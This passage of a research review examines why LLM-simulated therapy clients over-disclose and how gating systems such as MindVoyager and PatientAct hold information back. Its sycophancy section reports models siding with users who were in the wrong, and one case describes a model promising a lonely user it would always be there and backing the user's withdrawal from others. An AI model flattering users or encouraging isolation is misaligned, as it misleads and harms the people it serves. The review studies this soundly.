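A model may drift toward its partner's manner, as Li and colleagues' chatbots did. Another possibility, discussed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. That mode need not be the standard assistant, because *The Assistant Axis* found that models moved away from it in therapy-like conversations. But those models were playing the helper and Martin is the client, so the result doesn't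 show which way he would drift.

With a kind counsellor, both possible causes would lead to the same behaviour, because she invites explanations and developers train assistants to give them. A hostile counsellor would distinguish them. If Martin became hostile too, he would be following the counsellor, and if he calmly explained his grief while she insulted him, training would be the likelier cause.

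## Evidence on training: the pull toward agreeable, articulate answers

Post-training, the second proposed cause, rewards helpful, clear and agreeable replies. This could explain why a client is too open in his first reply and why he drifts towards cooperation in particular. Fading attention to the prompt can't explain either behaviour.

### From many speakers to one

The argument starts with base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. In simplified form:

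P(reply) = Σ P(reply, given the speaker and the conversation) × P(speaker, given the conversation)

The sum runs over speakers with different personalities, beliefs and moods. If a transcript opens with a man who resents being there, resentful speakers become more likely, and so do curt answers. Developers use post-training to make one speaker, the assistant, likely in almost every conversation. Kang and colleagues argue that after that, the speaker's personality depends very little on the conversation.

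A persona prompt has to work against this pull if Martin is to push back and give short, vague answers. It also has to keep him unaware that his father's death may be connected to the drinks he has when the house is quiet. He mentions both, so both facts are in the model's input, and a good assistant would connect them.

If this account is right, models without the assistant's training should be better at playing users and clients. Researchers have tested this mostly by simulating users of chatbots and customer services rather than therapy clients.

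### Models that imitate users

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a small base model to write the user's messages. They compared the resulting model, UserLM-8b, with assistant models prompted to play users, with instructions to spread information over several messages, avoid wordiness and make occasional typos.

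In one of their tests, which resembles a counselling question, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. If the simulated user gives one, it has slipped into the assistant's role. Across 2,000 questions, GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b.

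A real user might also guess at an answer, so the first test is a little harsh. But the slip happens in the user's second message, far too early for a long transcript to be the cause. Martin makes the same mistake when a counsellor asks why he drinks and he gives a complete explanation.

The most direct evidence against post-training comes from Naous and colleagues, who trained user models from both base models and their assistant versions. Those built on base models predicted real users' messages better. Among the assistant versions, the larger model was the worse starting point. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real messages, was 27.25, compared with 18.45 for the smaller one.

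Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their own assistant versions on five collections of conversations. The assistants predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well, while the base models predicted both about equally well. However, the assistants received little more instruction than to simulate the user and continue the conversation. The comparison therefore shows how post-training changes a model's default behavior, but not how far a detailed persona prompt could change that behavior.

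Kang and colleagues warn that base models can wander off the subject and lose track of the speaker's inner state in long conversations, a weakness that matters for Martin. Their solution is a tandem, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. Tandems had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. However, the experiments did not include resistant clients, and an assistant model choosing Martin's replies might favour the most articulate one.

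*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for user-trained models. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators were then given the same tasks. The simulators showed the familiar faults. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also used less accusatory language and tended to volunteer more specific information.

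But UserLM-8b scored only 62 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and groups of people compared with one another scored 93. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it included nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. The AI customer service agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. Removing the assistant's habits is therefore not enough, because a model playing Martin must also stay consistent with his history, his job and his particular way of misreading his own life.

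Zhou and colleagues also used their findings to try to improve the prompt for GPT-5-mini, and tested the new version on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They call this a small initial experiment and do not conclude that prompting can't work.

The choice of user simulator can affect the AI trained with it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two assistants, one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human data and the other with a role-playing model. When real users tested them, the first won 57% of comparisons. The advantage is modest, but developers who train AI therapists on simulated clients have reason to care about it.

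### Characters with something to hide

If post-training favours agreeable speakers, disagreeable characters should be harder to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters in four equal groups. Each model received a character profile and a scene, and model judges deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

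Martin would probably count as flawed but good, and those characters scored almost as well as the paragons. His guardedness could still cause trouble. Among villains, the "suspicious" and "paranoid" traits both drew an average penalty of 3.47, close to the 3.54 for "deceitful". The average for positive traits was 3.16, but the pattern isn't consistent, since "loyal" paragons drew 3.43.

In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 played both a manipulative queen and the secretive, paranoid king whose tower she wanted to enter. The king shouted and shoved her, but he also revealed sensitive family history, and the queen gave away the location of a key. Both characters were too open, though neither had become agreeable. A counselling school that checked only whether Martin sounded hostile could miss that he was too open as well.

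Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' trouble playing villains. They compared finished models with one another, not with their base versions, so there may be other explanations, such as schemers being harder to write than heroes. Letting models reason before they replied didn't help. Their villain portrayals scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without it.

### Agreement in long interactions

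Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. In counselling, it could lead Martin to accept whatever the counsellor seems to think about him.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sycophancy grows with real use. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, producing an average of 34,416 tokens each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this material in the input. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

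The table shows how often that happened without any context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added. A memory profile is a model's summary of the student, based on the conversations. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Added by the conversations | Added by a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
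| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |

Length alone does not explain these results. For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Still, conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of student context, so a post-trained model does not inevitably become more sycophantic.

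Jain and colleagues also had students rate how closely political explanations matched their own views. The ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model could work out the students' views. A counsellor's view of Martin is easy to work out because she keeps asking about his drinking and the quiet house.

All these models were answering as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy carries over to a character. The student counsellor could test this by offering Martin a wrong interpretation, for example that he drinks because of stress at work. A sycophantic Martin would agree. If he corrected her and explained that his drinking was really about his father, the problem would be the model's habit of explaining rather than its habit of agreeing.

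### Measuring distance from the assistant

Behaviour alone can't show whether Martin is turning back into the assistant, because a talkative client and a helpful assistant can produce similar sentences. *The Assistant Axis* describes a way to look inside the model. For the paper, Christina Lu and her colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts, jesters and hermits. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies. They also collected replies from the models in their ordinary assistant persona.

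While a model writes, each layer holds a long list of numbers called its activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these over the replies for each role, leaving out replies in which a model judge found that the model had not taken on the role. They then calculated:

Assistant Axis = average for the ordinary assistant − average across the fully played roles

A new reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high projection means that the model's activity resembles its activity as the assistant. The consultant, evaluator and tutor roles tend to have high projections, while the ghost, hermit and bard roles tend to have low ones.

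The assistant seems to inherit much of its character from people in the training text. When the researchers pushed two *base* models along the axis towards the assistant, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. If Martin moved the same way, he might well sound like a therapist. One practitioner had that complaint about the plain GPT-4 patient that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline.

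Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen limit. If h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the limit, then:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the limit is 10, the cap raises a projection of 7 to 10 and leaves a projection of 12 unchanged. The researchers applied the cap at several middle-to-late layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When prompts assigned the models a harmful persona, the cap cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

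That cap would be wrong for Martin, because it keeps the model close to the assistant. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula sets an upper limit instead, which might stop him from becoming too assistant-like. But that limit would not steer the model toward being a guarded delivery driver in particular. When the researchers pushed models far from the assistant, some produced mystical, theatrical prose.

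### Which way a client would move

Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations, which seems to contradict the post-training explanation, in which a simulated client drifts towards it.

The two claims concern different starting points. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the model had no persona prompt and played the helper. On the main dimension along which roles differ, which closely matches the Assistant Axis, the ordinary assistant sits within 3% of one end of the range, so it can move almost only away from that end. If Martin's prompt works at all, he starts farther from that end and could move in either direction.

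In one of their case studies, Qwen 3 32B played an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its first replies were far from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations and advice moved it closer. After enough explaining, it was back in the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is only one conversation, but the post-training explanation predicts this kind of return.

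The subject of the conversation is a more serious difficulty. If emotional talk itself pushes a model away from the assistant, it could push Martin away too. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. Messages disclosing painful feelings in their conversations tended to move the model away, but Martin's counsellor asks about feelings instead of disclosing her own. Judging by the broker's case, asking what Martin's father was like might keep him in character, while asking why he drinks more on Fridays might bring the assistant back.

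Moving away from the assistant persona doesn't make a model less agreeable either. In one therapy-like conversation, Qwen drifted away from that persona while promising a lonely user that it would always be there and supporting the user's plan to withdraw from other people. Martin could become too open whether the model moves toward the assistant persona or away from it.

*ContextEcho* doesn't settle the matter, because it also starts from the ordinary assistant. The study copied long coding sessions at several points and asked each copy questions such as which programming language it preferred. It then compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, a model that normally says it has no preferences might answer "Python". In the main comparison, 17 of the 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner.

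This drift was usually present at the first check and did not build up steadily. Its size is uncertain, because in a larger set of sessions, five model judges disagreed even about its average direction. It also varies among newer models, from a 1.20-point loss for Claude Opus 5 to almost none for GPT-6. The researchers measured the models' replies, not their activations, so a reply that expresses a liking for Python does not necessarily mean the model has moved along the Assistant Axis.

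So the findings don't conflict, but neither shows that a simulated client moves towards the assistant. The closest evidence is in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* by Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026). They had a model reflect on 720 real chats, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted its average activations as the assistant from its average activations as the user. The resulting direction points away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

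Pushing the internal activity of the small model Qwen 3.5 9B in the direction associated with the user made its messages shorter, more casual and less packed with information. In ordinary multi-turn simulations, the model's activity in that direction weakened as the conversation went on. The post-training explanation predicts this weakening, which is the best evidence here that a model simulating a person loses the role internally over time.

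It still doesn't measure Martin. The direction describes people who use chatbots, and deference is slightly towards the user's side, so a more user-like client isn't necessarily more resistant. The decline could also come from users talking about different things later in a conversation.

To decide the question, researchers could run Martin on an open model and record his projection on the Assistant Axis at every reply, while human raters separately score each reply for openness and insight. They would also need projections for the same model as an ordinary assistant and as a client prompted to be open and self-aware. If Martin's projection moved towards the assistant's as he opened up, that would strongly support the post-training explanation. If it moved only towards the open client's, he would have become a different client rather than the assistant.

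A rising projection could still be a result of Martin's explanations rather than their cause. Capping the projection at its level in his first reply would test this. If he then stayed guarded and coherent, the pull towards the assistant would probably be a cause of the explanations.

### When a model plays the counsellor

Many simulations use a second model as the therapist, which brings in another set of trained habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* covers 20-turn debates on controversial topics, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when both copies were neutral "discussants", so the opposing roles did not create the pattern.

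When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer in style than when each had debated its own copy. Some models shifted more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ends with the style it reaches when debating its own copy) to 1 (it ends with the style its partner reaches when debating its own copy), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.27.

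Some models also gave up the position they were supposed to defend. After each turn, every debater filled in a questionnaire about its stance. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, and some GPT opposers even became more supportive. Grok 4.1 kept a strong stance throughout. A persona prompt can therefore keep some models resistant for 20 turns, at least in a debate, where arguing back is part of the task.

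The model Martin talks to could matter as much as his prompt. If a developer tests two AI therapists on him and he opens up to only one, that therapist may be more skilful, or its underlying model may have a stronger influence on the model playing Martin. Running a deliberately poor session with each therapist model, like the one with the lecturing student, would help show which explanation is right.

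## Experiments that withhold information and track the client's state

Martin may also explain his grief because his prompt mentions it. If the prompt states that he drinks to avoid grieving, the model's input already contains the answer when a counsellor asks why he drinks. This third explanation doesn't require a long transcript or a model trained to be agreeable, so it can account for a client who is too open in his first reply. It also suggests keeping the fact out of the input until he is due to reveal it.

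Kim and colleagues built MindVoyager on the reasoning that a model with a full account of a client's mind tends to state most of it, including parts that a real client wouldn't recognise or express. In *Words Caught in the Heart*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how designers write the account. Case notes organise a client's experiences, beliefs and habits into a clinician's explanation, which the client may only partly understand.

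Removing the fact also tests the explanation. If Martin still connects his drinking with his father's death when nothing in his prompt links them, the model must have inferred the connection.

### How MindVoyager hides a client's beliefs

MindVoyager uses the client descriptions that psychologists wrote for Patient-Ψ and divides each into two parts. The external part covers situations the client can easily recognise and the thoughts, emotions and behaviour they trigger. The internal part covers the client's history, core belief, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies.

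In the external part of Kim and colleagues' sample description, the client misses his alarm, decides the whole day is ruined, and gets angry. He calls in sick, gets drunk in the morning and fights with his girlfriend. The internal part contains his history of substance abuse and rehab, the core belief "I am out of control", the belief that he can't change his situation, and his habit of avoiding his family.

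At the start of a session, the software masks the whole internal part. A very open client has three situations in his prompt, while a guarded one has only one, with the word "unknown" in place of the other two. The prompt tells the client that two unknowns mean he has no rapport with the therapist and should be vague or defensive, so the gaps also serve as instructions.

Two critics, both GPT-4o-mini, decide when to unmask the rest:

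1. **Rapport.** After every fourth exchange, one critic scores rapport from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more unmasks another situation.
2. **Questioning.** The other critic scores how well the therapist's questions help the client explore himself, also from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more unmasks the entire internal part.

The second check follows every exchange if the client is high in metacognition. If the client is low in metacognition, the check takes place every three exchanges according to the paper's main text, but every two according to its appendix. For that client, a session of 15 exchanges would include five checks by the first interval and seven by the second.

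If the therapist had a 30% chance of passing each check (an invented figure), she would uncover the internal part in 83% of sessions with five checks, 92% with seven and over 99% with fifteen. Low metacognition in MindVoyager therefore mostly delays this discovery. The delay also ends abruptly, because a single good question puts the client's history, beliefs and coping strategies into his next input all at once. MindVoyager has no setting for a client with a half-formed idea of his problem, such as a drinker who is slowly becoming aware of it.

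### Gates that open too easily

Kim and colleagues ran MindVoyager with six models as therapists. "Hard" clients were low in both openness and metacognition, and "easy" clients were high in both. The table shows the share of sessions in which the software unmasked everything. Camel is a small model trained on counselling data.

| Therapist model | Easy clients | Hard clients |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 98% |
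| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 57% |
| Camel | 78% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 45% |

Llama 3.1 70B uncovers everything in 98% of first sessions, so the client isn't very hard. The rapport critic is probably partly at fault, because it is instructed to judge mainly the client's latest emotional openness. A score of 4 requires the client to show things like consistent emotional depth and "authentic vulnerability". A client model that is too open by default can therefore earn its therapist a high rapport score, which gives the client more to disclose. A properly guarded client would keep the score low even with an excellent therapist.

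Under the critic's instructions, at most 30% of typical sessions should score 4 or 5. The software unmasks all three of a hard client's situations only if at least two of the checks after the fourth, eighth and twelfth exchanges receive such scores. Yet it unmasked all three in 80% to 100% of hard sessions, depending on the therapist.

Kim and colleagues checked that their scoring could tell good counselling from bad. On a public set of counselling conversations, GPT-4o-mini gave high-quality sessions an average of 3.61 for the whole script and 2.87 for the counsellor's utterances, compared with 2.24 and 2.18 for low-quality ones. Even the high-quality sessions averaged below the 4 needed to open a gate.

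The client may not state a belief even after it is unmasked. A second measure compared what the client said with the internal part of his description. Average scores were only 13 to 22, apparently out of 100, and about as low for easy clients as for hard ones. This counts against the simplest version of the third explanation, because the model often had the beliefs in its input without stating them clearly. However, the matching may have been too strict, and the prompt tells the client to convey his beliefs implicitly.

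There is better evidence that masking makes clients more realistic. Three experts preferred MindVoyager to Patient-Ψ in 72% of comparisons for easy clients and 92% for hard ones. The two systems differ in more than masking, so this preference doesn't show what caused the improvement. With GPT-4 as the judge, MindVoyager beat a client run by a prompt alone in 88 of 100 cases and tied in the other 12.

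### A client whose trust can fall

Masking a fact is a strange way to make a simulated client unwilling to share it, because he can't hold back what he doesn't have. Suppose Martin has had a warning at work for smelling of beer, and the software masks it. If the student asks whether drinking has ever caused him trouble at work, a real Martin would know the answer and dodge the question. The simulated Martin has no access to the warning, so he may sincerely say no and then contradict himself once the software unmasks it.

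PatientAct, the simulator that Sabour and colleagues published in August 2026, deals with this by signalling to the reply model that a subject is sensitive without giving it the secret. Part of the client's profile, including his current problem, what triggered it and how he copes, stays in the prompt throughout. GPT-5.4 divides the rest into separate memories and beliefs. It gives each item a trust threshold and a list of topics that make it relevant, and marks the item if the subject would make the client uncomfortable.

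Trust runs from 1.0 (refuses to engage) to 4.0 (fully open) and starts at 2.5. At 2.0, the client can share surface facts. Beliefs and automatic thoughts typically need 3.0, and the deepest memories need 4.0. The software then goes through these steps for each reply:

1. **Retrieval.** It looks for items related to the therapist's message. If trust meets an item's threshold, the client can use it. If not, and the item is uncomfortable, the software adds it to a list of blocked topics.
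2. **Reaction.** A model chooses one of seven emotional reactions, such as feeling understood, challenged or scared, and rates its intensity.
3. **Behaviour.** A model chooses one of eight behaviours, such as recounting events, exploring feelings or resisting. A blocked topic makes resistance likely, as does an intense reaction at low trust. After two or more replies of real therapeutic work, the client tends to pull back.
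4. **Form of resistance.** A resisting client can give minimal answers, wander off the subject, stay superficial, intellectualise, turn hostile, defend himself, or agree without engaging.
5. **Reply.** The software adds these choices and the permitted items to the therapist's message, and the model writes the client's words.
6. **Trust.** A model judges how the therapist's message affected the client. Trust stays the same, or moves by 0.25 for a slight change and 0.5 for a significant one.

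Suppose the threshold is 2.0 for Martin's five beers, 3.0 for his belief that asking for help is weak, and 4.0 for his father's drinking. The student asks whether anyone else in the family drank. Martin's trust is 2.5, so the software blocks the memory of his father, and Martin starts talking about his van. She goes along with the change of subject, and his trust rises by 0.25 to 2.75. Next she remarks, correctly, that being sent to counselling seems to have stung. His trust rises by 0.5 to 3.25, and he can now express the belief about weakness. If she then insists on hearing about his father, his trust falls back to 2.75 and the software withholds the belief again, though it stays in the transcript if Martin has already mentioned it.

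Three significant rises are enough to take a client from 2.5 to 4.0. Ordinary reflections and sensible questions are supposed to leave trust unchanged, so PatientAct's clients should open up more slowly than MindVoyager's, but Sabour and colleagues don't report how often their clients reached full trust. They say they adopted the pattern from real counselling, in which trust rises in small steps and falls in larger ones. But their printed steps are the same size in both directions, so any such pattern has to come from how often the model chooses each step.

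Two of the seven forms of resistance closely resemble the fault that PatientAct is meant to fix. A client who agrees with everything without engaging is hard to tell from a compliant model, and one who uses analysis and clinical language to avoid engaging may sound like the over-insightful clients that clinicians complain about. The other five forms would suit Martin better.

### Removing one part at a time

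Sabour and colleagues tested PatientAct with GPT-4o as the client in 40 invented cases of depression or anxiety, then removed one part at a time. One version let the client use every item regardless of his level of trust. Another put the whole profile in the prompt. The third kept the trust thresholds but dropped the steps that choose a reaction, behaviour and form of resistance.

They also retested three older simulators: Patient-Ψ, which has a fixed profile and style; AnnaAgent, which adjusts the client's emotions during the conversation; and ConsistentMI, the stage-tracking client by Yang and colleagues. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, first from people with backgrounds in psychology and then from a GPT-5.4 judge.

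| Simulated client | Resistance: people / model | Disclosure pacing: people / model | Realism: people / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 4.42 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| Without trust gating | 2.88 / 2.95 | 3.22 / 4.33 | 3.32 / 3.67 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 2.78 / 2.67 | 3.40 / 4.38 | 3.27 / 3.73 |
| Without reaction and behaviour steps | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.75 / 4.75 | 3.55 / 3.92 |
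| Patient-Ψ | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.15 / 3.83 | 3.05 / 3.33 | 2.83 / 3.17 |

Putting the whole profile in the prompt cut the human rating for resistance from 3.82 to 2.78, the largest drop of the three. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a full profile encourages disclosure regardless of the other instructions. That fits the third explanation, but the other results make it less clear.

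Dropping the reaction and behaviour steps cut resistance almost as much, to 2.98, even though the software still withheld the client's secrets. Withholding facts is therefore not enough to make a client resist convincingly. The model also has to be told how a reluctant person behaves. PatientAct does this at the end of the input before every reply, much as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden reminders in 2023, and this may explain some of its success.

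Removing the trust gate makes every item available, so nothing is ever blocked and the client also loses one of his main cues to resist. The fall to 2.88 could come from the missing cue as much as from the extra facts. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting the whole profile in the prompt while still blocking the sensitive topics.

Two components also helped in *MentalHospital* (2026), which builds simulated psychiatric patients from health records. A patient with the full record in its prompt was reasonably faithful to the facts but scored poorly on subjective ratings. Selective recall helped keep the patient from disclosing information too early, and a separate description of how that particular patient showed symptoms made it more expressive.

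### What the older simulators lacked

Patient-Ψ, the only one of the three older simulators that doesn't track a changing state, scored highest of the three on realism, with 3.52 to ConsistentMI's 2.83. Sabour and colleagues take this to mean that a good profile matters more than a dynamic mechanism, and that the mechanism can't make up for a shallow one. The size of the gap between the two scores also supports caution about state tracking.

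The retest may not have been a fair test of ConsistentMI, which Yang and colleagues designed for sessions that work towards a plan for change. In the retest, the clients had depression or anxiety, and the therapist was instructed not to push for solutions. In the printed example, the client ran out of things to say and spent the end of the session exchanging thanks and goodbyes.

That client also shows that stage tracking can keep a client from committing to change without keeping her from understanding herself. She was supposed to be in precontemplation, but by the seventh exchange she had explained that she avoids relying on people so that she doesn't have to worry about them pulling away.

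In the same case, the PatientAct client first asked to talk about something else, and later asked the therapist to help her understand why she kept second-guessing things. This pace is more believable, but the second request is fairly self-aware and would be a poor ending for a session with a client who is meant to see no problem.

Sabour and colleagues used the same gentle therapist in every session and told it to respect a client who changes the subject. PatientAct's trust rule specifically rewards that behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether its clients stay closed with a dismissive therapist, an ability the researchers found lacking in Patient-Ψ. Sabour and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, in *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026), their shared framework for simulators that otherwise use incompatible formats.

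### The judge that preferred the simpler client

People and the GPT-5.4 judge disagreed about which clients were best. The judge gave PatientAct its highest scores on all five measures, including coherence and emotional authenticity, when the reaction and behaviour steps were missing, but people rated that version below the full one on all five. Relying on the judge would have led Sabour and colleagues to remove these steps, which raised human ratings of resistance by 0.84 points.

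The judge also gave Patient-Ψ the highest score for disclosure pacing among the complete simulators, although its client described "walking on eggshells" around her partner by the fourth exchange. The judge's instructions had listed warning signs such as a client who is too articulate about his own psychology or accepts every reinterpretation. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour writing close to the normal style of GPT-4o, a model from the same family.

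This weakens the 88-to-0 result for MindVoyager, because a GPT-4 judge compared two clients that both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The experts' preferences are better evidence. The problem is widespread: *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of simulated depressed patients rely heavily on model judges.

### Disclosure measured exchange by exchange

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (June 2026) includes a record of how much the client disclosed at each point in the session, which the other trials lack. Its Adaptive Virtual Patient has three levels of disclosure: guarded, medium and high. Facts from levels above the current one are absent from both the prompt and the memory that the software searches, so the model can't reveal them early.

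GPT-4o-mini scores each message from the trainee from 0 to 2 on four skills. Three of them are forms of empathy: interpreting what the patient feels, reacting emotionally, and reflecting it back. The fourth is exploration, meaning questions that invite the patient to say more. The software then calculates:

points for a message = 0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration + small random noise

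total = 0.2 × the sum of the points so far

The patient moves to medium disclosure when the total reaches 4.5 and to high disclosure at 10. The researchers based the balance between empathy and exploration on a statistical model of nearly 2,000 hours of real therapy.

A trainee who shows no skill gains about 0.03 per message and would need 150 messages to reach medium disclosure. A trainee who asks Martin an excellent open question in every message but shows no empathy gains 0.2 × (0.15 + 6) = 1.23 per message, so Martin reaches medium disclosure at her fourth message and high disclosure at her ninth. Apart from the noise, the total never falls, so he would keep confiding in her even if she then insulted him. The researchers acknowledge that a trainee can keep advancing by repeating one skill.

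Twenty clinicians and trainees each had four conversations, two with adaptive patients and two with patients run by a prompt alone. One character, Alex, was grieving and talkative. The other, Sam, was guarded and hard to work with. The prompt-only versions had all the sensitive facts in their input from the beginning.

On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (high), the adaptive patients' openness rose from about 1.0 at the start of the session to 2.0 when it was 80% complete. The prompt-only patients started too open, at about 1.7, and hardly drifted from there, as the third explanation predicts. But the averages combine Sam with the talkative Alex, so they don't show how a guarded patient alone would have behaved.

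The baseline was also easy to beat, because its prompt didn't tell the patient to hold anything back. The researchers later replayed the trainees' messages to a version instructed to begin guarded and open up as trust grew. It disclosed sensitive material in 42% of its replies, compared with 15% for the adaptive patient, and stayed guarded in only 17%, compared with 53%. This is fairly good evidence that a plain instruction to be guarded doesn't limit disclosure as well as a gate does, at least for GPT-4o-mini. But the trainees had written those messages to a different patient, and some of the disclosure was consistent with the instruction to open up.

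The gate also did not fully control how much the patient disclosed. GPT-4o-mini labelled the level of disclosure in each reply, and its label matched the intended level in 65% of the adaptive patient's replies and 31% of the baseline's. Using a model as the judge is less of a concern here than in ratings of realism, because it only has to recognise what the patient has revealed. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the replies and scored the trainees.

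Participants saw little advantage in the gate for Sam. They rated her realism and usefulness about the same in both versions. They rated the adaptive version less responsive, at 2.70 out of 5 compared with 3.20, though this difference could be due to chance. A patient who gives short, vague answers for most of a brief conversation may seem unresponsive. One therapist thought the prompt-only Sam suited a very new trainee and the adaptive Sam a more advanced one.

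### Other rules for opening up

Designers can tie disclosure to things other than a running score. In *PUPPET* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote explicit rules that connect a therapist's interventions to changes in the patient's mental state, so a trainee can trace a bad reaction back to the mistake that caused it. In three clinical scenarios, PUPPET was more clinically faithful than the systems it was compared with. But experts may have to write more rules for each new kind of patient.

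*Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) links disclosure to personality. Its simulated medical patients have six broad traits, and a hidden state controls their style, their cooperativeness and what they disclose. Repeated, targeted questions gradually bring out the medical facts. That is sensible for a patient who forgets or plays down a symptom, but it could be the wrong rule for Martin, who might well become more resistant if a student asked him about his drinking for the third time.

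Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, criticise Schlager and colleagues' simulated patients for not responding to growing trust. In their own design, from November, the patient reveals a hidden fact only if the psychiatrist has earned enough trust and met a specific condition for disclosure, so neither kindness nor a well-aimed question is enough on its own. A learning algorithm picks the patient's feeling, attitude, type of reply and strength of behaviour from 672 combinations.

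In long consultations, a separate model summarises what the patient has already said, using his profile. The software first removes the hidden facts from that profile, because the summary could otherwise add one to the patient's memory before he was due to reveal it. Mohta and colleagues describe their system as work in progress and give no results, so there is no evidence yet that two safeguards work better than one.

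### Insight that a gate can't hide

Gating works best on discrete facts, such as a suicide in the family or a warning at work. If the fact isn't in the input, the model can't reveal it except by a lucky guess. Gating works less well on insight, because the model can produce it from facts the client is allowed to know.

Martin knows that his father has died, that the house is quiet and that he drinks in the evening. A designer can mask the sentence that says he drinks to avoid grieving, but a capable model can infer it from the other three facts. Masking his father's death would prevent this, but Martin was at the funeral, so he has to know about it. The student may also suggest the connection by asking whether he misses his father most in the evenings. Her question then becomes part of the transcript, which is not masked.

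A client's tone can also show insight he is supposed to lack. Kim and colleagues print part of a session with Alex, a man low in both openness and metacognition whose description mentions hostility. (He is not the grieving Alex of the adaptive patients.) He starts in character, saying he doesn't really know why he has come. Later he agrees that the therapist's suggestion might be worth a try and says it would be nice to manage his anxiety better. He has revealed no hidden belief, but he sounds as if he has accepted that he has a problem and wants help with it.

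PatientAct has a related weakness, because it withholds only part of the profile. The prompt for its sample client, a student and food service worker, always includes her coping patterns. One is that she tests whether people are safe by hinting at her distress and disengages if they play it down. Few clients could describe their own behaviour so precisely, but the model has this description from the first reply.

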